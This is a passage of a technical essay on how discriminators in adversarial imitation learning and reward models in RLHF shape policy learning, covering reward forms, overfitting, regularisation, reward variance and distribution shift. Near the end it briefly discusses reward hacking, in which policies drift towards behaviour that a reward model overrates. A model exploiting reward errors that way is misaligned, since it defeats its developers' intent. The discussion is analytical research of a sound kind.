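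When the discriminator is $D^*$, the first two terms of the objective equal $2\,\mathrm{JS}(\nu_E,\nu_\pi)-2\log 2$. JS is the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical and has a maximum of $\log 2$, reached when they don't overlap. In theory, then, the discriminator should be fully fitted before every policy update, because otherwise the update follows the gradient of a different objective. Ho and Ermon describe an earlier algorithm, for a related objective, that does this. It finds the reward that best separates the expert from the current policy, holds that reward fixed, and updates the policy with trust region policy optimisation (TRPO), a policy-gradient method that keeps each new policy close to the last one.

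The first of two reasons to depart from the theory is that the number of demonstrations is finite. Ho and Ermon prove that an unrestricted reward leads the policy to match the expert's distribution exactly, but they point out that this is useless in practice. In a large environment, most state-action pairs never appear in the demonstrations, and an exact match would require the policy to avoid all of those missing pairs. Their framework therefore includes a penalty on the reward function.

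The other reason is that the two distributions may not overlap at all. Suppose an expert's robot arm always stops exactly above a block. One policy stops the arm 1 cm away and another stops it 40 cm away. Neither policy ever stops the arm where the expert does, so the divergence is $\log 2$ for both, and the optimal discriminator gives both a score of zero. The second policy's score therefore doesn't improve if it moves from 40 cm to 39 cm.

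### Turning the discriminator's output into a reward

Orsini, Raichuk and colleagues (2021), in *What Matters for Adversarial Imitation Learning?*, compared four ways to compute a reward from $D$. They trained more than 500,000 agents on ten simulated control tasks, choosing dozens of settings at random for each agent. The logit $h=\log D-\log(1-D)$ is the network's raw output, before a sigmoid function converts it into a probability.

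| Reward | $D=0.001$ | $D=0.5$ | $D=0.9$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| $-\log(1-D)$ | 0.001 | 0.69 | 2.30 |
| $h$ | −6.91 | 0 | 2.20 |
| $\log D$ | −6.91 | −0.69 | −0.11 |
| $-h\,e^{h}$ | 0.007 | 0 | −19.8 |

The last form did much worse than the others, and Orsini and colleagues suspect that its extreme values are the cause. The first form, from the original GAIL paper, worked best with human demonstrations, and the logit $h$ worked best with demonstrations from another trained agent. With an optimal discriminator, the first form minimises the Jensen-Shannon divergence and the logit minimises a Kullback-Leibler divergence. The latter makes the penalty infinite for visiting a state the expert never visits. A simulated agent may be unable to match a person's timing exactly, so the first form's finite penalty is probably more forgiving.

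The sign of the reward also matters when an episode can end early, for example because a robot falls over. The reward $-\log(1-D)$ is always positive, so a policy can earn more just by staying upright. On the tasks with variable episode lengths, this form of reward did much better than the others. The advantage disappeared when Orsini and colleagues added a dummy state that continues after an episode ends, so that the rewards no longer favoured long episodes. A policy can therefore improve on these benchmarks even when it learns little about the expert from the discriminator.

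### Two discriminators and four samples

The reward $-\log(1-D)$ equals the discriminator's loss on a sample from the policy, so training the discriminator until this loss is near zero also brings the policy's reward near zero.

Suppose the policy tries four actions in the same state, numbered from the worst imitation of the expert to the best. Each action's advantage is its reward minus the mean reward of the four. "Rescaled" means divided by the standard deviation, as many implementations of PPO do with a batch of advantages. The scores are invented.

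| Action | Moderate $D$ | Advantage | Rescaled | Near-perfect $D$ | Advantage | Rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (worst) | 0.20 | −0.22 | −1.27 | 0.0010 | −0.00005 | −0.45 |
| 2 | 0.30 | −0.09 | −0.51 | 0.0012 | +0.00015 | +1.34 |
| 3 | 0.40 | +0.06 | +0.37 | 0.0009 | −0.00015 | −1.34 |
| 4 (best) | 0.50 | +0.25 | +1.41 | 0.0011 | +0.00005 | +0.45 |

The moderate discriminator assigns action 4 about an even chance of having come from the policy, and the other actions a fairly high chance. The resulting advantages are in the right order, so the update makes the better imitations more likely.

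The near-perfect discriminator correctly identifies all four actions as the policy's. Its largest advantage is about 1,600 times smaller than the moderate discriminator's, so without rescaling the policy barely changes. Rescaling restores the size of the update but doesn't correct the ranking of the actions. The update still favours action 2, the second-worst imitation, and pushes hardest against action 3, the second-best.

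Using the logit as the reward has much the same effect as rescaling. The near-perfect scores then give advantages of −0.04, +0.14, −0.15 and +0.05, which are large enough to train on but are in the same wrong order.

Rescaling does not restore the signal because the tiny differences in reward do not rank the actions correctly. The discriminator's training does little to fix the ranking, since the loss on each of these actions is already about 0.001 and ranking them correctly could hardly reduce it further. The ranking depends mostly on how the network happens to behave between the expert's data and the policy's.

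Tucker, Gleave and Russell (2018) used a similar rescaling in *Inverse reinforcement learning for video games*. After each discriminator update, they shifted and scaled the rewards to a fixed mean and standard deviation, because the policy's value estimates still reflected earlier versions of the reward. This keeps the scale steady but can't restore information that the scores have lost. They treated the lost information as a separate problem, caused by training the discriminator on too little data.

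### A correct classifier can be a poor teacher

In *Task-Relevant Adversarial Imitation Learning*, Żołna, Reed and colleagues (2019) trained simulated robot arms from camera images, with 100 human demonstrations per task. To test an extreme case, they replaced the discriminator with an oracle that gave every expert frame a reward of 1 and every agent frame a reward of 0, so it was never wrong, even on new data. On a block-lifting task, agents trained on the oracle's rewards scored about half as much as agents trained by the paper's own method. When the scene also contained two irrelevant blocks, the oracle-trained agents learned almost nothing. Their partial success on the simpler task probably came from the demonstrations, which the training software mixed into the agent's stored experience with their rewards of 1.

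Unlike the noisy comparison labels in the previous section, the labels here are all correct, because each frame is labeled with its actual source, the expert or the agent. But the reward model may be able to tell the two apart easily using features that have nothing to do with how well the agent performed the task.

Żołna and colleagues made demonstrations easy to recognise by giving the robot's gripper a different colour in them. The robot then learned the lifting task less well with the ordinary discriminator. A check on held-out demonstrations would not reveal this problem, because the gripper has the same colour there as in the training demonstrations.

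Their discriminators also overfitted to the training demonstrations. On the task with two irrelevant blocks, Żołna and colleagues compared scores on the training demonstrations with scores on 25 new ones. The ordinary discriminator's scores approached 1 on the training demonstrations but fell below 0.5 on the new ones, which it therefore classified as the agent's. It had memorised the 100 starting layouts of the blocks. When the agent's training episodes began from those same layouts, the discriminator could no longer use them to identify the expert, and the agent learned much better. Held-out demonstrations would detect this kind of overfitting, so they could in principle help decide when to stop training the discriminator.

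The paper's remedy uses the first ten frames of each episode, when neither the expert nor the agent has done much of the task. Any difference between the two at that point is probably irrelevant to the task. Whenever the discriminator classifies at least half of these frames correctly, the method reverses its training on them, so that the discriminator unlearns the differences it was using. On the task with two irrelevant blocks, where the maximum score is 200, the agent's best score in the first 12 hours was about 5 with the ordinary discriminator. Randomly changing the images, such as by cropping them or altering their brightness, raised this to about 30. The early-frame method alone reached about 10, and the two methods together reached about 180.

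The same paper uses "actor early stopping", which ends the agent's episodes early while the discriminator continues to train. The software restarts an episode when the discriminator's score stays above the episode's median so far for ten steps in a row. The agent's data then contain few successful endings, so the discriminator can still treat success as a sign of the expert.

### What happens when the policy stands still

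In *Noise-conditioned Energy-based Annealed Rewards (NEAR)*, Diwan, Urain and colleagues (2025) measured how quickly a discriminator becomes perfectly accurate. They used Adversarial Motion Priors (AMP), a descendant of GAIL that learns from motion-capture clips, to train a simulated humanoid to walk. They paused the policy after 0.5, 2 or 5 million samples, then retrained the discriminator to tell the paused policy's movements from the expert's. The discriminator reached 100% accuracy within 75 iterations, and its scores for the policy's movements fell rapidly towards zero.

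In another experiment, they paused the policy after 2, 5 or 10 million samples and kept training the existing discriminator. The rewards varied widely from one run of the same policy to another, though less so for the later policies. In the first experiment, the scores were nearly constant, but they measured accuracy after the sigmoid, while this experiment used the raw logits. As in the four-action example, differences too small to see in the probabilities can be large in the logits.

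The high variance alone doesn't show poor learning, although Diwan and colleagues interpret it that way. Runs of the same policy can differ in quality because its actions are partly random, and a useful reward should vary with quality. Showing that the variation is noise would require comparing the rewards with an independent measure of each run's quality.

Both experiments also give the discriminator an advantage that it lacks in normal joint training, where the policy keeps changing. AMP worked well under normal conditions when Diwan and colleagues compared it with their own method, which fits the reward to expert data alone before the policy starts training. AMP had the lower pose error on four of six motions and tied on a fifth, although their method often produced smoother movement. They say it is unclear why adversarial methods work as well as they do, and suggest that the policy's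 changing behaviour may keep the discriminator from becoming perfect.

### Fewer discriminator updates, or more?

If that suggestion is right, the balance between discriminator updates and policy updates should matter. Guo and colleagues' algorithm updates the discriminator once every $k$ policy updates, where $k$ is adjustable. Few direct tests of the balance exist, and their results disagree.

In Tucker and colleagues' experiments, updating the discriminator less often seemed to work better. They trained agents to play two video games from eight demonstrations each. Their baseline trained the discriminator after every 1,024 steps of play, which they considered too little data. In the alternative, the policy trained on several such batches before the discriminator was updated on all of them. In Catcher, where a paddle catches falling blocks, this made the largest difference of any change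 they tried, and the best agents came close to the expert. In the racing game Enduro, the baseline scored zero and the alternative scored some points, but far fewer than the expert's 400 or more.

However, this change gave the discriminator more data as well as fewer updates, and Tucker and colleagues left separating their effects to later work. Their own explanation is about the amount of data.

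In most of Orsini and colleagues' experiments, the discriminator and the policy trained on the same number of batches. Doubling the number for the discriminator slightly improved results on a set of tasks with a simulated robot hand. These were among the harder tasks, where restraining the discriminator usually mattered more, so the result counts against a general rule that fewer updates are better. Perhaps a discriminator with other restraints on it can safely take more steps.

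An undertrained discriminator can also harm the policy. Orsini and colleagues started with a policy that had already learned to copy the expert's actions. Its quality usually dropped quickly once joint training began, because the discriminator and the value network still had random weights. The initial copying helped very little in most environments.

### Restraining the network instead

Of the restraints that Orsini and colleagues tested at scale, a lower learning rate is the most similar to training the discriminator for less time, because it makes each update smaller and the same number of updates changes the network less. Without any other restraint, the discriminator did best at a learning rate of $10^{-6}$, 100 to 300 times lower than the best rates for the policy. Even lower rates did no better. With most of the other restraints in place, the learning rate mattered much less.

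Those other restraints limit which functions the discriminator can learn. A gradient penalty adds a loss term that discourages the discriminator's output from changing too steeply between expert data and policy data. Spectral normalisation limits the steepness directly by dividing each weight matrix by the largest factor by which it can stretch an input.

The robot arm shows why a limit on steepness helps. Suppose the discriminator's logit is 2 at the expert's stopping point and can fall by at most 0.1 per centimetre. A stop 1 cm away then scores at least 0.87, while a stop 40 cm away can score as low as 0.12. To separate the expert from a policy that stops at many distances, the discriminator does best to lower its score steadily with distance. The policy then gets a higher reward for stopping closer, even though it has never stopped where the expert does.

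Stopping the fit early can have a similar effect to limiting the discriminator's steepness, because a lightly trained network's output usually changes gradually with its input. However, in joint training the discriminator normally keeps its weights from one round to the next. A cap on the steps per round limits how far it can get ahead of the policy in that round, but unlike a direct limit on steepness, it doesn't prevent the discriminator from becoming very steep after thousands of rounds.

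In Orsini and colleagues' comparison of seven methods, spectral normalisation did best overall. Gradient penalties came close behind, as did dropout and weight decay, which are both standard in ordinary machine learning. Dropout worked best when it randomly switched off half of the inputs and three quarters of the hidden units, and weight decay worked best when it was far stronger than is usual elsewhere. On the four easiest tasks, the methods gave at most a minor improvement over a well-tuned discriminator that used none of them. The benefits appeared on the humanoid and robot-hand tasks, and were larger with human demonstrations than with synthetic ones.

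On the two tasks with human demonstrations, a method called PUGAIL did better than spectral normalisation. The ordinary loss treats everything the policy does as a negative example, even when the policy has begun to act like the expert. PUGAIL instead assumes that some fraction of the policy's behaviour is good enough to count as expert behaviour. Setting this fraction to 70% worked well on most tasks.

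This evidence favours limiting the discriminator's steepness over limiting its training steps, at least on hard tasks. Spectral normalisation and gradient penalties worked across a wide range of learning rates, whereas a discriminator with neither needed a carefully chosen one. But the comparison is indirect, because it uses the learning rate as a stand-in for the number of steps. On easy tasks, a low learning rate may be enough.

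The variational discriminator bottleneck, which Peng and colleagues proposed in 2018, limits how much information about each input reaches the discriminator's final decision. Miao and colleagues later used a similar bottleneck for preference models. Orsini and colleagues did not include Peng's method among the seven they tested, so their results don't show how it compares with the others.

These general restraints are all unreliable when an irrelevant feature consistently separates the expert from the agent. In Żołna and colleagues' experiments, spectral normalisation did slightly better than ordinary GAIL but still failed when irrelevant blocks were present. They argue that strong regularisation can make the problem worse, because the irrelevant feature is often easier to learn. The same concern applies to early stopping, since a discriminator stopped after a few steps may have learned the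 colour of the gripper and little about lifting. Similarly, a preference model stopped early may have learned mainly to reward length.

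## How does a reward model's stopping point change what the policy learns?

Training a reward model for longer can change the policy in two ways. The reward model may start to rank different behaviour highest, or it may keep the same ranking but widen the gaps between scores. The size of these gaps affects how far the policy moves from its reference model and how fast it learns, but reward model benchmarks mostly measure ranking.

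### Smaller gaps act like a stronger KL penalty

The effect of gap size is easiest to calculate for a policy that has fully optimised the KL-penalised objective from the first section. At that optimum, moving a little probability from one response to another cannot raise the objective. For a single prompt, this requires $r_\phi(y)-\beta\log\big(\pi(y)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\big)$ to have the same value for every response. Solving for $\pi$ gives

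$$\pi^*(y)=\frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r_\phi(y)}{\beta}\right),\qquad \frac{\pi^*(y_1)}{\pi^*(y_2)}=\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_1)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_2)}\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r_\phi(y_1)-r_\phi(y_2)}{\beta}\right),$$

where $Z$ makes the probabilities sum to one.

Suppose a prompt has two possible responses, equally likely under the reference model, and $\beta=0.5$. If the reward model scores the better response 1 point higher, the odds in its favour are $e^2$, or about 7 to 1, and the policy produces it 88% of the time. A gap of 3 points leaves the ranking unchanged but raises the odds to $e^6$, or about 400 to 1, and the policy produces the better response 99.8% of the time.

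Only the ratio of the gap to $\beta$ matters here, so a gap of 3 with $\beta=1.5$ gives 88% again. Dividing every gap by three has the same effect on the final policy as tripling $\beta$.

Training a reward model for fewer steps usually leaves smaller gaps between the scores of good and bad responses, because the model starts out unable to distinguish them and each gradient step widens the gaps a little. Stopping early therefore affects the policy much like a stronger KL penalty. The two are equivalent only if every gap shrinks by the same factor, and in practice the reward model learns to separate common kinds of response first.

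Larger gaps can help the policy even when they make the reward model overconfident. The reward model from the second section ranks 70% of pairs correctly and always separates them by 1 point. At $\beta=0.5$, a policy trained on it picks the better of two initially equally likely responses 65% of the time. If further training stretches every gap to 5 points without changing any ranking, the held-out loss more than doubles, but the policy now picks the better response 70% of the time. However, a language model chooses among far more than two responses, and larger gaps then move probability towards the highest-scoring one, which the reward model may have badly overrated.

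### What rescaling removes

Many training programs rescale rewards to unit variance before the policy uses them. In the two-response example, each reward lies half the gap away from the mean, so the standard deviation is half the gap. Dividing the rewards by it always makes the gap 2. At $\beta=0.5$ the policy then produces the better response 98.2% of the time, whether the original gap was 1 or 3. Rescaling therefore removes the effect of early stopping on the size of the gap and leaves only its effect on the ranking.

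When training uses many prompts, the result of rescaling depends on which responses' rewards are rescaled together. Yang, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Accelerating RLHF Training with Reward Variance Increase*, sampled 10 responses to each of 500 prompts and rescaled the rewards using the mean and standard deviation of all 5,000. Part of that standard deviation comes from differences between prompts, since a reward model may score every response to one prompt above every response to another. These differences don't help the policy choose between responses to the same prompt, and the Bradley-Terry loss doesn't control them because it only compares responses to the same prompt.

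A briefly trained reward model could therefore still have small gaps between its scores for the same prompt after this kind of rescaling. Suppose the average scores of different prompts have a standard deviation of 1, while responses to the same prompt have a standard deviation of 0.1. Differences within prompts then make up about 1% of the total variance. If longer training raises the standard deviation within prompts to 1, that share rises to 50%.

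Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a common policy-gradient method for language models, rescales each prompt separately. It samples a group of responses to the prompt and computes each one's advantage as

$$\hat A_i=\frac{r_i-\operatorname{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_n)}{\operatorname{std}(r_1,\dots,r_n)}.$$

Multiplying all the rewards by a constant doesn't change the advantages this formula gives. But the formula also turns tiny, meaningless differences in score into full-sized advantages, as rescaling did with the near-perfect discriminator.

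### When a small change in score changes the ranking

A few more steps of reward model training may change the scores only slightly but still change which response scores highest. Xu (2025), in *The Policy Cliff*, analyses how the optimal policy depends on the reward. If no reward changes by more than $\varepsilon$, the optimal value of any action changes by at most $\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)$, where $\gamma$ is the discount factor. The values therefore change smoothly, but the optimal policy can change abruptly when two actions have nearly equal values, as often happens when a question has several good answers.

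For example, suppose one checkpoint scores response A at 1.00 and response B at 0.99, and the next checkpoint reverses the two scores. Without a penalty, the optimal policy switches from always producing A to always producing B. With the penalty at $\beta=0.5$ and equal reference probabilities, the probability of A falls only from 50.5% to 49.5%. Xu proves a general result of this kind for an entropy bonus, which makes the policy change smoothly with the reward but also act more randomly. The analysis covers optimal policies, and a short training run may stop well before it reaches one.

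When a reward model gives two answers nearly the same score, stopping its training at a different checkpoint may change which one it ranks higher. This does no harm if the answers are equally good. But if one is sound and the other merely persuasive, the choice of checkpoint could decide which kind of answer the policy learns to produce.

### Are moderately accurate reward models better?

In *The Accuracy Paradox in RLHF*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024) reported that training with moderately accurate reward models produced the best language models. They used PPO to train three sizes of T5, an older family of language models, to write long answers to ambiguous factual questions. Separate reward models judged whether the answers were relevant, factual and complete. They scored the trained policies with three other reward models that they considered highly accurate.

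| Task | Training steps of the reward models | Their test accuracy | Accuracy of the model used as judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance | 2–2,852 | 49–69% | 69.6% |
| Factuality | 2–1,256 | 64–77% | 77.8% |
| Completeness | 30–5,730 | 44–70% | 70.9% |

The result is relevant to early stopping only if the accuracy levels came from fits of different lengths. The reward models were very probably checkpoints from one fit per task, or at least separate fits that stopped at different points. Chen and colleagues don't say outright that they saved checkpoints, but they give a range of training steps for each range of accuracies, their plots use the number of steps as an axis, and all the reward models had the same architecture.

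The size of the effect is harder to establish because the paper shows it only in plots and gives no number for the difference between the best policy and the policy trained on the most accurate reward model. For the smallest T5, the scale of the relevance plot runs from roughly 0.4 to 0.7, which covers all the reward models, including barely trained ones.

Chance could explain part of the result. The paper lists a single random seed in its settings, and it compares the best of many policies with one particular policy. If each task had ten equally good reward models and the policies differed only by luck, the most accurate reward model would produce the best policy one time in ten. There would then be a 39% chance that it never did so in any of the nine combinations of three tasks and three T5 sizes. The judges were also at most about one percentage point more accurate than the best reward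 models they were meant to check, and the relevance judge was wrong about 30% of the time.

Chen and colleagues suggest that the most accurate reward models led to overfitting. That explanation is incomplete, because they measured accuracy on test data, where an overfitted reward model should do worse. But a reward model could become more accurate on the test answers while becoming less accurate on the policy's own answers, which they did not measure.

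Larger gaps can't explain the results on relevance and factuality, because only completeness had a continuous score. The policy received +0.3 or −0.3 for relevance and +0.5 or −0.5 for factuality, however confident the reward model was. Training the reward model longer could change which parts of an answer received the positive reward, but not the size of that reward.

### Slow learning from an accurate reward model

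Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, explain how a reward model can rank every response correctly and still be of little use for training. What matters in their analysis is the reward variance, which measures how far apart the reward model scores the responses that the current policy is likely to produce. For one prompt,

$$\operatorname{Var}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}[r_\phi(y)]=\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}_{y,y'\sim\pi_\theta}\big[(r_\phi(y)-r_\phi(y'))^2\big],$$

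where $y$ and $y'$ are two independent samples from the policy. Accuracy depends only on the sign of each difference, while variance depends on its size.

Suppose the policy chooses between two responses and produces the better one with probability $p$. A reward model that scores the better response higher by any gap $g > 0$ is perfectly accurate on this pair, but the gradient depends on the sizes of both $g$ and $p$. If a single weight controls the log-odds of the better response, the gradient of the expected reward is $p(1-p)g$. This is 0.25 when $p=0.5$ and $g=1$, and falls to 0.0025 if the gap is 0.01. It is also small, about 0.001, if the gap is 1 but the policy produces the better response only once in a thousand attempts.

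Razin and colleagues prove that low variance slows learning for any policy that generates text token by token from a softmax. The time needed to gain a given amount of expected reward is at least proportional to

$$\Big(\mathbb{E}_{x}\big[\operatorname{Var}_{y\sim\pi_{\theta(0)}}[r_\phi(x,y)]\big]\Big)^{-1/3},$$

where $\pi_{\theta(0)}$ is the starting policy and the average runs over the training prompts. The limit applies to gains in the true reward as well as in the reward model's score. A small gradient at the start would not be enough to prove this, because the gradient might grow quickly. The proof shows that the higher derivatives of the objective are small too, which prevents such rapid growth.

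If every gap shrinks to a third, the variance falls to a ninth and the minimum time roughly doubles. The real delay may be longer, because the gradient in the two-response example falls to a third. The theorem assumes exact gradients and extremely small steps.

A second theorem compares two reward models for policies that have a separate weight for every response. One ranks every response correctly but gives nearly equal scores to the responses the policy is likely to produce, so learning can take arbitrarily long. The other gets almost every ranking wrong but scores one good response much higher than the rest, so the policy learns to produce that response fairly quickly, provided it was not too rare at the start.

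This also explains why the best reward model can differ between policies. Suppose one reward model gives a high score only to good answer A, and another only to good answer B. A policy that often writes A but almost never writes B will learn quickly from the first reward model. It will learn slowly from the second, because nearly all its samples will get the same low score. A policy that often writes B but almost never writes A would do better with the second.

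### What the variance experiments measured

Razin and colleagues tested these ideas on the language model Pythia-2.8B. They treated the scores of an existing reward model, ArmoRM, as the true reward, and trained five new reward models on comparisons labelled with those scores. The five differed in how many of their training prompts had responses from the policy itself rather than from a standard dataset. A sixth model used the true reward with the gaps between scores compressed, which kept the ranking perfect but lowered the variance. They put all the rewards on a common scale before measuring the variance.

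| Reward | Variance | Accuracy on the policy's responses | Accuracy on the dataset's responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned, 100% of prompts with policy responses | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| Learned, 75% | 0.616 | 65.6% | 73.2% |
| Learned, 50% | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| Learned, 25% | 0.438 | 61.6% | 75.4% |
| Learned, 0% | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| True reward, compressed | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |
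| True reward | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |

The policy was trained on each reward for six epochs, and every run was repeated three times. The compressed reward raised the true reward significantly more slowly than less accurate reward models did. In the first couple of epochs, training on a learned reward model worked better than training on the true reward. With longer training, the policies trained on learned reward models stopped improving sooner, and their true reward could fall.

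After one epoch, the correlation between a reward model's variance and the policy's gain in true reward was 0.83. For accuracy, the correlation was −0.28 on the policy's responses and −0.51 on the dataset's. The average of variance and accuracy predicted the gain best, with a correlation of 0.94. These correlations come from only a few reward models. The negative values are also partly due to the compressed model, which was designed to have perfect accuracy but low variance, and Razin and colleagues note that accuracy doesn't always correlate negatively with improvement.

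Another experiment shows that variance alone is not enough either. Razin and colleagues used four published reward models to train several policies from the Pythia and Llama families. The best reward model differed from policy to policy. The least accurate one had the highest variance for every policy and produced the largest rise in its own score, but not the largest rise in true reward.

### The cost of stopping too soon

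Training a reward model for less time usually leaves smaller gaps between its scores, so these results imply that stopping too soon can slow the policy's learning. If the policy has a fixed training budget, it may finish with a lower true reward even though the reward model ranks responses correctly. This is an inference, because the reward models in the experiments differed in their training data, not in how long they were trained.

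Uniformly small gaps are easy to correct. If all the gaps are a third of their intended size, tripling the policy's learning rate and dividing $\beta$ by three restores the original updates under plain gradient ascent. Multiplying the rewards by three has the same effect, but neither method corrects a poor ranking.

The experiments with T5 and Pythia both suggest that reward models should not be chosen by their accuracy on a fixed test set, but they have different implications for when to stop training. The T5 results support stopping before accuracy peaks, whereas the theory of reward variance implies a risk in stopping too soon. An intermediate stopping point could satisfy both. The theory has stronger support, because Razin and colleagues derived a mechanism, varied it deliberately and repeated their runs.

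Reward variance might also explain part of the T5 result. Chen and colleagues found that the reward models that trained the best policies gave more variable rewards than the most accurate ones on relevance and completeness, but less variable rewards on factuality. However, they measured variation during training, which includes the change in rewards as the policy improves, rather than the spread among responses to one prompt at the start.

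### Later tests of the two explanations

In *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) tested on a larger scale whether a reward model's accuracy predicts the policy's gain in true reward. The team, which overlaps with Razin's, trained four language models of 1 to 3 billion parameters with each of 13 reward models, running each pair three times. The correlation stayed below 0.4 and was sometimes negative. This supports the claim that accuracy is a weak guide, but it doesn't show that moderate accuracy is best. The 13 reward models also weren't checkpoints from a single training run, so the experiment isn't a replication of the T5 result.

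Their theory shows how a less accurate reward model could lead to a better policy. In a simplified setting where responses share no features, each response's logit grows at a rate equal to its probability times its advantage. Suppose the best response has a true reward of 1 and a probability of 1%, a mediocre response has a reward of 0.8 and a probability of 30%, and all the others have a reward of −1. The average reward is −0.44, so the advantages are 1.44 for the best response and 1.24 for the mediocre one. Their growth rates are therefore 0.014 and 0.37.

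The policy therefore concentrates on the mediocre response. As the policy's average reward approaches 0.8, the gradient nearly vanishes, and the policy can take arbitrarily long to find the best response. If the reward model wrongly scores the mediocre response at −1, only the best response has a positive advantage, and the policy moves straight towards it.

Shang and colleagues saw a similar problem when they trained Qwen3-1.7B to satisfy two constraints at once. Giving half the reward for each constraint could lead the policy to learn only the one it already satisfied more often. Rewarding only answers that met both constraints could avoid this, although partial credit worked better in some other cases.

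An early checkpoint could help the policy if its errors happened to lower the scores of common, mediocre responses. It could also slow learning if it gave middling scores to common, bad responses. Other errors hardly matter, such as those on responses the policy almost never produces. A checkpoint's overall accuracy does not distinguish between these cases. Shang and colleagues therefore devised a measure that ignores ranking errors when the reward model scores the worse responses below the policy's current average. This measure usually predicted the gain in true reward better than ordinary accuracy did, but its correlation with that gain also stayed below 0.4.

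A separate group, Yang and colleagues, tried to speed up training by raising the reward variance directly. For each group of eight responses, their method spreads the rewards as widely as possible within fixed limits, without changing their average or reversing any ranking. They trained Pythia with GRPO using two published reward models and ran each version four times. The adjusted rewards led to a significantly higher true reward after the same number of steps.

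This supports the variance theory less than it seems to, because GRPO divides each group's rewards by their standard deviation, which cancels any uniform increase in spread. The benefit must come from the changed pattern of rewards. For example, with four equally likely responses and limits of 0 and 1, the method turns rewards of 0.9, 0.6, 0.5 and 0.2 into 1, 1, 0.2 and 0. After GRPO's rescaling, the second response's advantage rises from 0.2 to 0.99, the same as the first's.

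Researchers also use reward variance to choose training prompts. *LLM-as-a-Tutor* (2026) describes methods that discard prompts the policy nearly always or never answers correctly, or that sample prompts in proportion to their reward variance. Those methods check correctness automatically, and the paper extends the idea to rewards based on written criteria.

The RewardBench 2 runs described earlier are closer to a direct test of the stopping point. Some of those reward models trained for different numbers of epochs, which seemed to make little difference to the policies. All of them had trained on at least tens of thousands of comparisons, whereas the T5 experiments included reward models stopped after two steps. The stopping point may matter much more early in training than after the first full epoch.

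## How does the changing policy alter the data the reward model sees?

A reward model fitted to an early policy's behaviour may have very little data on what a later policy does, as the junction example in the first section showed. Training the reward model for more or less time doesn't add the missing data.

### A straight line fitted to a curve

In a hypothetical example, behaviour is a single number $x$ between 0 and 4, and its true reward is $x-x^2/4$. The true reward rises from 0 at $x=0$ to 0.75 at $x=1$ and a peak of 1 at $x=2$, then falls to 0.75 at $x=3$ and 0 at $x=4$. The reward model can only be a straight line. For simplicity, the designers fit it directly to true rewards, although many comparisons of $x=0$ with $x=1$, or of $x=3$ with $x=4$, would give the same slopes.

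The first policy produces only 0 and 1. The line $0.75x$ fits the data at those points perfectly. It gives $x=4$ a score of 3, so the policy moves to 4, where the true reward is 0. The designers then collect new data at 3 and 4, around the policy's new position, and refit the line to those points alone. The new line slopes down, so the policy goes back to 0.

| Reward model | Data at | Result of the fit | Policy goes to | True reward there |
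|---|---|---|---|---|
| Line | 0, 1 | Slope +0.75 | 4 | 0 |
| Line | 3, 4 | Slope −0.75 | 0 | 0 |
| Line | 0, 1, 3, 4 | Flat | No preference | – |
| Quadratic | 0, 1, 3, 4 | The true reward | 2 | 1 |

A straight line can't fit the pooled data, because the true reward rises and then falls. A quadratic fitted to the same data recovers the true reward, including the peak at 2, where there was no data. With only the points at 0 and 1, however, a quadratic can still be wrong. For example, $0.5x+0.25x^2$ fits both points exactly but gives $x=4$ a score of 6, which is further from the true reward than the line's 3.

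Suppose the designers stop the first fit halfway, at a slope of 0.375. The error at $x=4$ falls from 3 to 1.5, but 4 still has the highest score, so stopping early changes where the policy ends up only if something else restrains the policy. If a penalty of $(x-0.5)^2/4$ keeps it near its starting region, the full slope takes the policy to 2, the best point, and the half slope takes it only to 1.25. With a penalty half as strong, the full slope takes it to 3.5 and the half slope takes it to 2. As in the previous section, stopping early acts like a stronger penalty, but it doesn't correct the direction in which the reward model pushes the policy.

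The line's error is $x(x-1)/4$, which is zero at both data points and largest at 4. A policy that maximises the learned reward maximises the true reward plus this error, so it tends to move towards behaviour that the reward model overrates. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes the same pattern in language models, where strong optimisation pushes the policy towards outputs that were rare in the reward model's training data.

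### Low average error, high error elsewhere

When the reward model learns from preferences, a change in the policy changes which inputs the reward model sees but not the right answer for each input. Statisticians call this covariate shift.

Suppose that policies $\pi_1,\dots,\pi_M$ produced the training data, with policy $\pi_m$ contributing a share $q_m$. If $r^*$ is the true reward, the reward model's expected squared error on its training distribution is

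$$E_{\text{train}}(\phi)=\sum_{m=1}^{M}q_m\,\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim\nu_{\pi_m}}\Big[\big(r_\phi(s,a)-r^*(s,a)\big)^2\Big].$$

The average weights each state-action pair by how often the old policies produced it, so an error on a pair they never produced has no weight, however large it is. The next policy's updates depend on a different average, over $\nu_\pi$, in which that pair may be common. For example, the line fitted at 0 and 1 has zero training error but an error of 3 at the point the policy moves to.

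Tang, Chen and He (2026), in *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation*, bound how much worse the error can get. Write $\bar\nu=\sum_m q_m\nu_{\pi_m}$ for the whole training distribution. In the notation used here, their result is

$$\Big|\,\mathbb{E}_{\nu_\pi}\big[r_\phi-r^*\big]\Big|\;\le\;C(\pi)\,\sqrt{E_{\text{train}}(\phi)},\qquad C(\pi)=\sqrt{\mathbb{E}_{\bar\nu}\left[\Big(\frac{\nu_\pi}{\bar\nu}\Big)^2\right]}.$$

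The left side is the policy's average learned reward minus its average true reward. The proof rewrites this difference as an average over the training data, with each pair weighted by $\nu_\pi/\bar\nu$, and then applies the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality. The factor $C(\pi)$ is 1 when the policy's behaviour matches the distribution of the training data exactly, and it grows as the policy concentrates on behaviour that is rare in that data.

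Suppose 1% of the training data in the example had come from $x=4$ and the rest from 0 and 1. The line $0.75x$ would have a mean squared error of $0.01\times3^2=0.09$, whose square root is 0.3. A policy that always produces 4 makes that point 100 times more common than it was in the data, so $C=\sqrt{0.01\times100^2}=10$. The bound is $10\times0.3=3$, which equals the error at $x=4$. Refitting the line to this mixture lowers its slope only to 0.47, and the policy still goes to 4. Without any data from $x=4$, $C$ is infinite and the bound places no limit on the error.

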